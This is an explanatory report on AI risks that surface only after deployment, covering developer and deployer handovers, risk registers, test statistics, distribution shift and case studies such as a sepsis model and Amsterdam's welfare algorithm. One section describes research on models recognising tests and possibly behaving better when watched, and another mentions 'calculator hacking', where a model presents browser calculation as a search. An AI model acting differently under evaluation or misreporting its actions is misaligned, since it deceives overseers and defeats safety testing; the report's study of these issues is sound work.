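# AI risks that appear only after deployment, and how developers and deployers can hand over risk management

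## Who builds, who operates, and what a risk assessment contains

Before anyone puts an artificial intelligence (AI) system into use, an ex ante risk assessment identifies and rates the ways the system could cause harm. Some risks appear only after people have worked with the system in a particular place for months or years. Post-deployment review means repeatedly revising the assessment based on that experience. Many organisations run AI systems that another company built, so the organisation that made the first assessment is often not the one that gains the experience. Managing the risks then requires a handover, which is an agreed transfer of a risk from one organisation to another, along with the evidence and duties attached to it.

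### Developers, deployers and integrators

A developer is an organisation that builds an AI system or model. A deployer operates the system in its own work and under its own authority. (The European Union's AI Act uses the word "provider" for the organisation that puts a system on the market under its own name.)

In an invented example, a company (the developer) builds a tool that reads hospital patients' electronic records and alerts ward staff when a patient seems to be developing sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. A hospital (the deployer) buys the tool and runs it. Sepsis is a plausible target for such a tool because treatment is urgent. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes how earlier recognition could plausibly lead to earlier antibiotics and so improve survival, but it adds that the studies reporting fewer deaths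 were not randomised.

There may also be an integrator, which builds the developer's model into a larger product or connects it to the deployer's other systems. For the sepsis tool, this could be the hospital's electronic records vendor, whose engineers decide which parts of a record reach the tool and how often. In practice, the records vendor is often the developer as well. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports, from a national survey, that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI connected to their records in 2024. Of those hospitals, 80% used models from their records vendor, 52% used models from other outside companies, and 50% used models they had developed themselves. These shares add up to far more than 100%, so many hospitals must use more than one source.

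A hospital that writes its own sepsis model is both developer and deployer. No contract separates the people who assessed the model from the people who use it, although the data science team and the ward nurses may still know little of each other's work. Hospitals with their own models seem more likely to evaluate models locally, according to research by Nong and colleagues described in *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2025). The same research found local evaluation more common in hospitals with high operating margins and in those belonging to larger groups, so money and staff may explain as much of the difference as being both developer and deployer does.

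The roles are harder to tell apart when a product rests on a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task and which other organisations use to build their own systems. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, suggests that an organisation identify its roles, such as producer, provider or customer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) argues that these roles can overlap, because some large companies are both producers and providers, and a customer who trains a model further for its own purposes begins to look like a producer. The paper also reports that there is no standard way to list the dependencies in such a supply chain, or to divide responsibilities where one organisation's component meets another's, and says that this leaves blind spots at those points.

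### The risk management cycle

Most organisations that manage risk formally follow some version of the cycle in ISO 31000, a general standard not written for AI. Ziosi and colleagues use its structure to survey the whole field, and take their safety terms from a companion guide on preventing harm to people.

The cycle starts with scoping, in which the organisation states what the system is for, who will use it, under what conditions, and how much risk it will accept. Older industries can define acceptable risk very precisely. Ziosi and colleagues report that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. The sepsis company has no such figure to adopt. It might decide that the tool is only for adult wards, that nurses will receive the alerts, and that the tool may miss no more than a stated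 share of sepsis cases.

The next step is identification, in which the organisation looks for hazards (things that could cause harm) and the events through which they would cause it. In one structured method, a group works through prompts such as "what if the blood results arrive late?" In another, engineers break the system down into components on paper and ask how each could fail. During analysis, the organisation estimates how likely each harm is and how severe it would be, and combines the two into a risk. During evaluation, it compares that risk with the limits it set at the start. If the risk is too high, the organisation moves to mitigation, adding safeguards until the risk is acceptable or giving up the plan. The risk that remains with the safeguards in place is called the residual risk.

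Monitoring and review run alongside all five steps, as do record-keeping and consultation, and their findings can send the organisation back to any earlier step. Ziosi and colleagues leave these activities out of their paper to keep it manageable, but they note that existing frameworks tend to treat scope and objectives as matters for early planning, even though they also recommend that organisations keep revising them. A developer can revise the scope of the sepsis tool only if it gets information from the wards where the tool runs.

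### One line of a risk register

This work usually produces a risk register, a list of known risks with each one's rating, safeguards, and risk owner. The owner is the named person or body answerable for the risk and able to act on it. Ziosi and colleagues say a register should also record the assumptions behind each entry, the method used to identify the risk, and every later change. *Improving safety claims in digital health interventions* explains that risks in health software are commonly rated on a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of severity.

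One line of the register for the sepsis tool, turned on its side, might look like this. All of its entries are invented.

| Field | What the company can enter before release | What depends on the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The tool gives no alert although a patient is developing sepsis | Nothing essential |
| Cause | Recent readings are missing from the patient's record | Which readings arrive late, on which wards, and why |
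| Likelihood | 2 out of 5, from tests on past records of other hospitals | How often readings arrive late on its own wards |
| Severity | 5 out of 5: late treatment, organ failure, possibly death | How soon staff would notice the illness without an alert |
| Safeguard | An on-screen notice when the readings are more than an hour old | Nurses who go on checking patients by hand |
| Residual risk | A provisional rating that assumes the safeguards work | A rating based on how well they work in practice |
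| Owner | The company's head of product safety, for faults in the software | A named senior nurse, for the response on the wards |

The company can complete the hazard entry and most of the severity entry on its own. Its likelihood score is less reliable because it applies only where nurses enter readings promptly. Prompt entry is therefore a condition of use, which is something that must be true in operation for the developer's risk assessment to remain valid.

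One such condition can change a risk's ranking considerably. Many organisations rank risks by multiplying the two scores, and the company's figures give 2 × 5 = 10 out of a possible 25. Suppose that readings on the hospital's night shift regularly arrive three hours late, and that the true likelihood there is 4. The product is then 20, which does not mean twice the danger of 10, because the scores are rough ranks, but would move the risk well up the list. The software has not changed, and nobody at the company has any reason to reopen the register.

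The owner's cell may be harder to fill than it looks. Among the hospitals in the survey that Chang and colleagues analysed, 74% said that more than one body was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. A special committee was the most common answer, at 66%. Chang and colleagues compare this arrangement to the layers of control in banks. Several bodies can check one another's work, but sharing accountability does not settle who may switch the tool off outside working hours.

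*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) shows how much risk assessment a developer can do before release. It examines the AI Clinician, a research model that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. Working with clinical experts, the team defined four hazardous situations. One was giving a patient with low blood pressure little or no fluid and no vasopressors, which can lead to organ failure and death. In a database of past intensive care records, very low blood pressure occurred at 2.9% of some 984,000 decision points, and clinicians had left it untreated in this way in just over half of those cases. After the team retrained the model with a penalty for all four kinds of hazardous decision, its recommendations were hazardous at 1.9% of the decision points, compared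 with 2.2% for the clinicians.

The table by Festor and colleagues is close to a risk register. It gives the hazard, the harm, the frequency, the change to the model and the remaining uncertainty, such as the lack of an agreed threshold for low blood pressure among doctors. But every number in it comes from old records. Nobody had yet acted on the model's advice at a bedside, so the analysis could not cover how doctors would respond to it. Festor and colleagues call their approach necessary but not sufficient, and say that safety considerations "are only meaningful once scoped within the wider clinical setting".

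### The dilemma of control

The difficulty is older than AI. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology studies, gave the classic account of it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them while they can still change the technology, and Collingridge argued that this seldom happens. Early on, when a technology is easy to change, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify intervening, yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, cite the passage to page 19 of the book.

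*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's own example, the car. In 1908 engineers could have altered its design with little trouble, but no one could have foreseen the air pollution or the problem of lead in petrol. Decades later the harms were plain, but so much else depended on the existing design that it was hard to change. The sepsis tool could follow the same course on a small scale. Before release, the company needs only an afternoon to change which readings the tool uses. Once the tool has been on the wards for a year, the hospital has trained its staff around the alerts and rewritten its procedures, so every change disrupts something else.

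Collingridge concluded that people should favour decisions that are easy to correct, so that mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to undo. Croy objects that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and a developer cannot decide how much to spend without some idea of how frequent and serious the mistakes will be, which is the knowledge Collingridge says is missing. Croy answers that most technologies fall somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. That seems right for AI tools in hospitals. The company cannot predict the night shift's habits, but it can predict that late readings would matter, so it can tell the hospital what to watch.

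Collingridge also advised keeping other options open and stopping a technology from becoming too entrenched. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers often neglect these recommendations and reduce his advice to watching for errors. Keeping manual checks for sepsis in good working order lets a hospital switch the tool off, which it may be unable to do once those checks lapse.

*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (Van de Poel, 2015) responds to the dilemma by treating the introduction of a new technology as a social experiment. A technology with little operating experience behind it will probably have consequences that nobody expected, however carefully its developer tried to anticipate them. Introducing it is therefore already an experiment, and those responsible should run it as one. The paper draws on three codes for research on human subjects, including the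 Nuremberg Code, to derive sixteen conditions for doing so responsibly. These include monitoring, the ability and willingness to stop, and a gradual increase in scale.

Van de Poel's framework still requires risk assessment before release. Its first condition is that no other reasonable means of learning about the risks remains, so laboratory and field tests come first. For the sepsis tool, the framework's main addition is the ninth condition, which requires a clear distribution of responsibilities for setting up, monitoring, adapting and stopping the experiment. In a clinical trial, an investigator answers for all of these. Van de Poel observes that a new technology in society usually has no such person, and that companies, engineers and public bodies each hold part of the responsibility. The argument is moral, and van de Poel offers the conditions as a framework for debate, not as a checklist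 with measured results.

Early evidence suggests that developers did not think of release this way. *Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 21 scientists and engineers at Australia's national science agency, held between February and April 2021. They worked on subjects from computing to health and land management. The researchers recruited volunteers by email, followed up participants' recommendations of other people, and stopped when the interviews brought nothing new. They concluded that ethical risk assessment was "done-once-and-forget", meaning that a team did it at one step of development and did not return to it. Many interviewees wanted to monitor their systems after deployment but had little guidance on how to do it. One said of the longer term, "whether the stuff works in 10 years, it's not under our control".

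The phrase is now repeated without the detail behind it. Lu and colleagues support it by quoting a single case, a lengthy privacy assessment, and do not say how many of the 21 interviewees worked in the same way. *Towards Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes the analysis more fully, explaining that three interviewers coded the transcripts independently and checked one another's results. It reaches the same judgement, but from the same interviews. The interviews record how people at one research agency talked about their work in early 2021, before today's general-purpose models, and do not measure current practice.

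The results of the 2024 hospital survey look better, though it covered deployers in another country. Of the hospitals with predictive AI, 79% said they evaluated or monitored models after implementation. Only 58% did so for all or most of their models, and 18% did not know whether they evaluated or monitored any. These figures do not show whether anything the hospitals learned reached the developer's register.

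This leaves the questions of why even a careful developer's first assessment misses some risks, and who keeps the assessment up to date once another organisation is running the system.

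## Why tests before release miss rare failures

A developer can run thousands of tests before release, but users may then run the system millions of times. A failure too rare to appear in the tests can therefore happen every day.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails on a fraction p of occasions, and that the result of one test gives no clue to the result of the next. A single test passes with probability 1 − p, so n tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n clean tests wants to know the largest p that could plausibly have produced them. By convention "plausibly" means with a chance of at least 5%, so the limiting value of p solves the equation

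(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3. The upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is therefore about 3/n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons for any series of more than 30 patients, because some surgeons were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or no complications. By this rule, a surgeon who has done 100 operations without a complication still cannot rule out a complication rate of 3%.

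If an AI system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is at most 3 in 10,000. If people use the system a million times a day, that allows up to 300 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one a day would take three million tests without a failure. A single failure in the original 10,000 would raise the limit to about 4.7 in 10,000.

The 300 is an upper limit on the long-run average, not an estimate of it, and the true rate could be far lower, or zero. A particular day could still exceed 300. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, point out that people have wrongly used the rule to cap the number of future events.

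The company with the sepsis tool might run it on 10,000 stored sets of readings and get a risk score every time. A hospital that scores 300 patients every hour produces 7,200 scores a day. Despite the clean test, the tool could still fail to give a score about twice a day without any warning, and staff on a busy ward might not notice.

### When the tests are not independent or not typical

The rule requires independent trials. Suppose the 10,000 sets of readings came from only 100 patients, with 100 sets each. If the tool fails because of something about the patient, such as a rare blood disorder, that patient's readings will tend to pass or fail together. The company has then run closer to 100 trials than 10,000, and the limit is nearer 3 in 100. Testers of language models have the same problem when they produce thousands of prompts by making small changes to a few dozen templates. Failures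 can also cluster in use, so an average of two a day may mean months with none and then many in one night.

The rule also requires tests that match real use, because its limit applies only to the mix of situations tested. Suppose that 1% of real uses involve cases the tests left out, such as patients on dialysis. Ten thousand clean tests put no limit on the failure rate for those patients. In the worst case, the system fails every time for them, which at a million uses a day adds 10,000 failures to the 300. More tests of the original kind would reduce only the 300. This is the danger of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build and test a system and the data it receives in use.

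A mismatch between test prompts and ordinary use can also make a system look worse than it is. Developers often choose difficult or hostile prompts, so the failure rate in tests may be far higher than in ordinary use. Such tests are useful for finding weaknesses, but they are a poor way to estimate how often people will encounter them.

### How far a car must drive

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock used this arithmetic to work out how many miles driverless cars would have to cover to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

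That is the easiest version of the question because it assumes the cars never fail. The report also covers cars that sometimes fail, and repeats the calculation for less serious events.

| What the driving has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure rate is no higher than for human drivers, after a perfect record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
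| The failure rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| The failure rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

The 8.8 billion miles are based on the 96 deaths needed for a reasonably precise estimate. Driving 11 billion miles gives the tester an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. If the cars were only 5% better than people, the same chance would require 215 billion miles. Testers can therefore measure how often a car has minor crashes long before they can measure how often it kills someone. Testing the sepsis tool will likewise reveal false alarms much sooner than a rare combination of circumstances that leads to a death.

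Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. This is almost the distance in the table's first cell, and Waymo drove it largely by operating its taxi service. By its own count, its cars had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. This is strong evidence about serious crashes, but it does not separate deaths from injuries. The miles come from five metropolitan areas, and Waymo notes that its operating cities have no appreciable snowfall, so the record provides little evidence about driving in snow.

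Kalra and Paddock proposed supplementing road tests with simulation and other methods, running pilot studies, and writing rules that regulators would revise as evidence arrived, rather than having developers wait for billions of miles of test driving. They still expected some uncertainty to remain when self-driving cars went on sale.

### Forecasting from near misses

Counting passes and failures discards information about how close each test came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses that information to predict failures that no test has yet produced. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse the same request 999 times and give dangerous instructions once. The paper calls the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour the query's elicitation probability. Researchers can measure it by asking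 the same question many times, or sometimes calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to words.

Most of the danger lies in the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and more users will find worse ones. To predict how much worse, Jones and colleagues turn each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values. In extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs, there are three possible shapes for the top end of such a distribution. They assume the Gumbel shape, for which the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

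In an invented example, the worst query among 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), and the worst among 1,000 has one of 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³). The tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by three quarters. If the trend follows a straight line, every further tenfold increase does the same. At 10,000 queries the exponent becomes −2.25, so the worst query would succeed about once in 180 attempts. At 100,000 queries it becomes about −1.7, which is about once in 50 attempts.

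The researchers tried this on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models that the AI developer Anthropic released in 2024. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when predicting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was much larger, about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have missed badly, although nearly all the probabilities involved were tiny. Forecasts that are too low are dangerous because they reassure a developer who should be worried. This method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

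Most of those experiments tracked one exact sentence of harmful instructions, which takes little compute to measure. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled complete answers and counted any that contained the key ingredient. The forecasts in that experiment were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed on more than half of its attempts.

The sepsis company could apply the same idea by recording how far each past sepsis patient's score lay above the alert threshold, as well as whether an alert fired. Many scores just above the threshold would be a warning, even if the test missed no cases.

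These forecasts have limits that matter for deployers. Someone has to define a behaviour before measuring it, so the method can't predict a harm that nobody has thought of. The largest deployment in the experiments was about a thousand times the size of the test, whereas widely used models answer billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues also took test queries and later queries from the same source, and did not study users who adapt their requests to the model's weaknesses or use the model in new settings.

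### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a test is a fair sample of how the system behaves in use. This assumption may be wrong for large language models, even when the test questions are realistic, because the models can often detect that they are being tested.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real transcript, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and found that, in all of them, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from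 real ones using the model's internal activity.

A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted, so researchers also look for unprompted remarks about testing in its written reasoning. Li and colleagues cite the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research described a rise from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late stage of another training run. The two sets of figures come from different tests, so their levels are not comparable.

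Whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is less clear. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that recognition has already influenced the results of tests for misaligned behaviour. The literature review in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) gives a more mixed picture. It describes a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did, and another which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. That caution seems right, because knowing that a model can spot a test is not enough to work out how far to correct the result.

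If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, test results can greatly understate its failure rate. Suppose it fails in 3 of every 1,000 real uses, never fails when it recognises a test, and recognises 99% of tests. Among 10,000 tests, only about 100 show its ordinary behaviour, and the chance that it passes all of those is about 74%. The tester will then probably see no failures, apply the rule of three, and get an upper limit of 3 in 10,000, a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests that the model can recognise would make the tester more confident without removing the error. Tests can also overstate the failure rate, since a model may misbehave because it takes the situation for a simulation in which nothing has consequences.

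A sepsis tool that only converts readings into a score has no obvious way to do this. The problem would arise if the company added a general-purpose model to it, for example to summarise a patient's record for the nurse who receives an alert.

### Replaying real conversations

One response is to build tests from real conversations instead of writing artificial ones. In 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published a method called production evaluations, in which a tester takes a real conversation, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. In 2026 the company extended this method to simulate a whole release, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

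The team samples recent conversations with the current model, removes identifying information, and cuts each one off after a user's message. The unreleased model writes the next reply. An automated process searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and another model grades them for known kinds. The share of bad replies is the forecast for how often the model will misbehave after release. Once the model is released, the team grades real traffic the same way and compares the results, so the forecast, unlike an ordinary test score, can be corrected.

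Replayed conversations contain few of the clues that reveal a test. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts, it labelled 99% to 100% of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Its reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, across about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and a comparison was possible, replay predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the only release for which the team fixed its forecasts before seeing the outcome, replay was no more accurate overall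 than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. It had an advantage mainly where rates had changed a lot, which is where a developer most needs a forecast.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live service, and expect better engineering to reduce them.

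Replay is harder when a model acts as an agent, editing files or sending requests to other systems. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so the team had a second model imitate the systems' responses. With access to the original files and records of past responses, the imitation was realistic enough that a model asked to pick the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time.

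Tests before release still can't reliably detect very rare failures. OpenAI puts the lowest failure rate it can detect at about one in 200,000 messages, so at a million messages a day, a failure just below that rate could occur about five times daily without having been found in testing. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a replay of a million.

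Replay also needs a past conversation to start from, so it works only for uses that already exist. People make new kinds of requests when they get new tools, and they ask more of a more capable model. In a related experiment, Sheahan and Carroll (2026, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*) replayed about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 with recent models. On average, the predictions were within about a factor of three of real rates. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents, which were rare in the old conversations, than for the rest.

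For organisations that build on someone else's model, the source of the sampled traffic matters as much as its age. In their main study, Williams and colleagues excluded traffic from business accounts and from the API that other companies use to connect their products to OpenAI's models. If the sepsis company used one of those models to write its summaries, the sample used for the published forecasts would not include its traffic.

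The company could run its own replay by feeding a new version of the tool records from hospitals that already use the current one. But a hospital that has never used the tool only has patient records from when nurses worked without the tool's alerts.

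## How a new setting changes the risks

Software that a developer has tested thoroughly at one hospital can make different mistakes at another, or the same mistakes can do more harm there. Harvey (2026) warns in *Sharp focus* that a different mix of patients or different data can lower a medical model's performance, and that the decline may go unnoticed for months.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

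A predictive model learns from past cases that pair inputs with an outcome. For the sepsis tool, the inputs are a patient's readings and the outcome is whether the patient develops sepsis. A new hospital can differ in the inputs, in how common the outcome is, or in how the two are related.

Statisticians call a change in the inputs alone covariate shift. For example, a hospital may admit many more patients over 85, even though an 85-year-old with given readings is no more likely to develop sepsis there than anywhere else. The tool's estimates are then less reliable if its training data included few such patients.

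A change in how common the condition is, called label shift or prior shift, changes what a score means. For example, a score might correspond to a 30% risk in a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis. At a hospital where 2% do, and where sepsis looks the same in those who have it, the overall odds of sepsis are 2:98 instead of 10:90, or about 0.18 times as high. The odds for that score shrink in the same proportion, from 30:70 to roughly 8:100, so the score means a risk of about 7% there.

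Concept shift occurs when the same reading means something different in a new setting. A high white cell count often points to infection, but chemotherapy suppresses white cells, so a cancer patient with a severe infection may have a low count. Such differences can arise even within one hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared nine services of a single hospital. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Some of that gap may only reflect how many patients each service had, since significance is harder to reach in a small group. Machine learning models maintained their performance better across the services than scores based on fixed rules.

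If the hospital shares the inputs, the developer can detect a change in them within days, even without knowing which patients became ill. Concept shift is harder to detect because someone has to compare the readings with what later happened to the patients, and the hospital holds those records.

### The same tool in two hospitals

Suppose the sepsis tool has a sensitivity of 80% (it raises an alarm for 80% of patients with sepsis) and a specificity of 90% (it raises no alarm for 90% of patients without sepsis). Both figures are the same in two hospitals, which differ only in how common sepsis is.

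| Per 1,000 patients | First hospital (10% have sepsis) | Second hospital (2% have sepsis) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 80 | 16 |
| Patients without sepsis | 900 | 980 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 80 of 170, or 47% | 16 of 114, or 14% |

The last row is the positive predictive value. Almost half of the alarms in the first hospital are for patients who have sepsis, compared with one in seven in the second, so a nurse in the second hospital has good reason to finish another task before responding.

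Suppose, for illustration, that nurses respond promptly to 90% of alarms in the first hospital but only 50% in the second. Because of the tool, 72 of the 100 patients with sepsis in the first hospital get a prompt visit, compared with 8 of the 20 (40%) in the second. The share of patients the tool protects is nearly half lower in the second hospital, even though the company's tests were accurate about the software in both places.

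The second hospital could raise the score at which the tool sounds an alarm. If that cut sensitivity to 60% but raised specificity to 98%, the tool would raise 12 correct alarms and about 20 false ones, so about 38% of its alarms would be correct. It would miss 8 patients instead of 4, but if nurses went back to answering 90% of alarms, about 11 patients would get a prompt visit instead of 8. On these figures the less sensitive setting is safer, and the company could not have worked that out without knowing how the hospital's nurses respond.

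### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, an American vendor of electronic health records, released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model against the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had scored each patient every 15 minutes. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%).

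The Epic Sepsis Model's area under the curve, the chance that it scored a random patient with sepsis above one without, was 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5. The team counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, which Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* describes as within Epic's recommended range. At that threshold, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About 12% of its alerts were correct (843 of 6,971). Only 183 of those 843 patients had not received antibiotics in time, and these are the patients an alert could have helped most.

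Epic had reported much better results. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but said the two sides defined sepsis differently. Epic had used billing codes, which the researcher considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. So part of the gap came from predicting different things, not from anything unusual about Michigan's patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, and doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already.

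*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the area under the curve ranged from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83 (good) in outside studies of the sepsis model's first version.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had all made this adjustment. The second version was better at every site, with an area under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. But most of its alerts were still false, with only 13% to 26% correct when the threshold was set to catch 60% of cases.

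The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital like Michigan that copied Emory's threshold would miss far more than 40% of its cases, even though the software would appear to work normally.

The two-hospital example held sensitivity and specificity fixed, but specificity differed among the four systems. MetroHealth in Cleveland had less sepsis than Michigan (1.8% of the visits analysed, against 4.1%), so a developer who corrected only for how common sepsis was would have expected its alerts to be correct less often. They were correct more often, 20% of the time against 13% at Michigan, because specificity was 96% at MetroHealth and only 83% at Michigan. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that the model works better on infections that patients already have when they arrive than on those that develop during a long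 and complicated stay.

A buyer could also easily overlook that, in the first hour after a patient arrives, the model gives no reliable score unless a blood count is available. Because of this, the researchers had to leave out between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The number of patients the tool can protect therefore depends on how quickly a hospital draws and analyses blood.

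### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

Google developed a system that checks photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand to study its use (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). Before the system arrived, nurses took the photographs and typically emailed several weeks' worth at a time to a specialist, who replied after one to two weeks. The system could give a result during the visit.

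Google's eye-screening AI had learned from high-quality scans, and its designers made it reject images below a set standard to protect accuracy. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Staff told patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or paid leave. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing photographs they believed showed healthy eyes. The system also had to upload each image, and at one clinic with a slow connection, staff screened only ten patients in the first two hours.

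Rejecting poor photographs is a sensible way to reduce the risk of a wrong diagnosis, but in these clinics it also created the risk that a patient who needed treatment would never make a second trip. A developer's accuracy figures would not show this risk if they covered only the images the system accepted.

Several nurses also hoped that the system's results would back up their own readings, which doctors tended to dismiss. "They don't believe us," one told Beede and colleagues. A nurse who wants confirmation may treat a disagreement with the system differently from one who wants a first opinion, and that affects which errors anyone catches.

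Despite these problems, the model may have read the images well. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a prospective study of 7,651 Thai patients between December 2018 and March 2020, in which the system was 94.7% accurate in detecting sight-threatening retinopathy. Retina specialists checked every image for safety. The programme referred 31.5% of the patients, some for disease and others because their images were unusable or their eyesight was poor.

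### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a model, Smart Check, to select welfare applications for investigation. The city was both developer and deployer, so no information had to pass between organisations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three newsrooms, describes the city's efforts to make the model fair, which included bias tests, outside consultants and meetings with a council that represented welfare recipients. The council opposed the project and in March 2022 called for it to end, though the city dropped age and some other variables in response.

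Amsterdam's welfare fraud model scored applicants on 15 characteristics, none of them nationality or gender, and was trained on 3,400 past investigations. In 2022 the city ran it on about eleven months of recent applications. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that investigators re-examined the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one.

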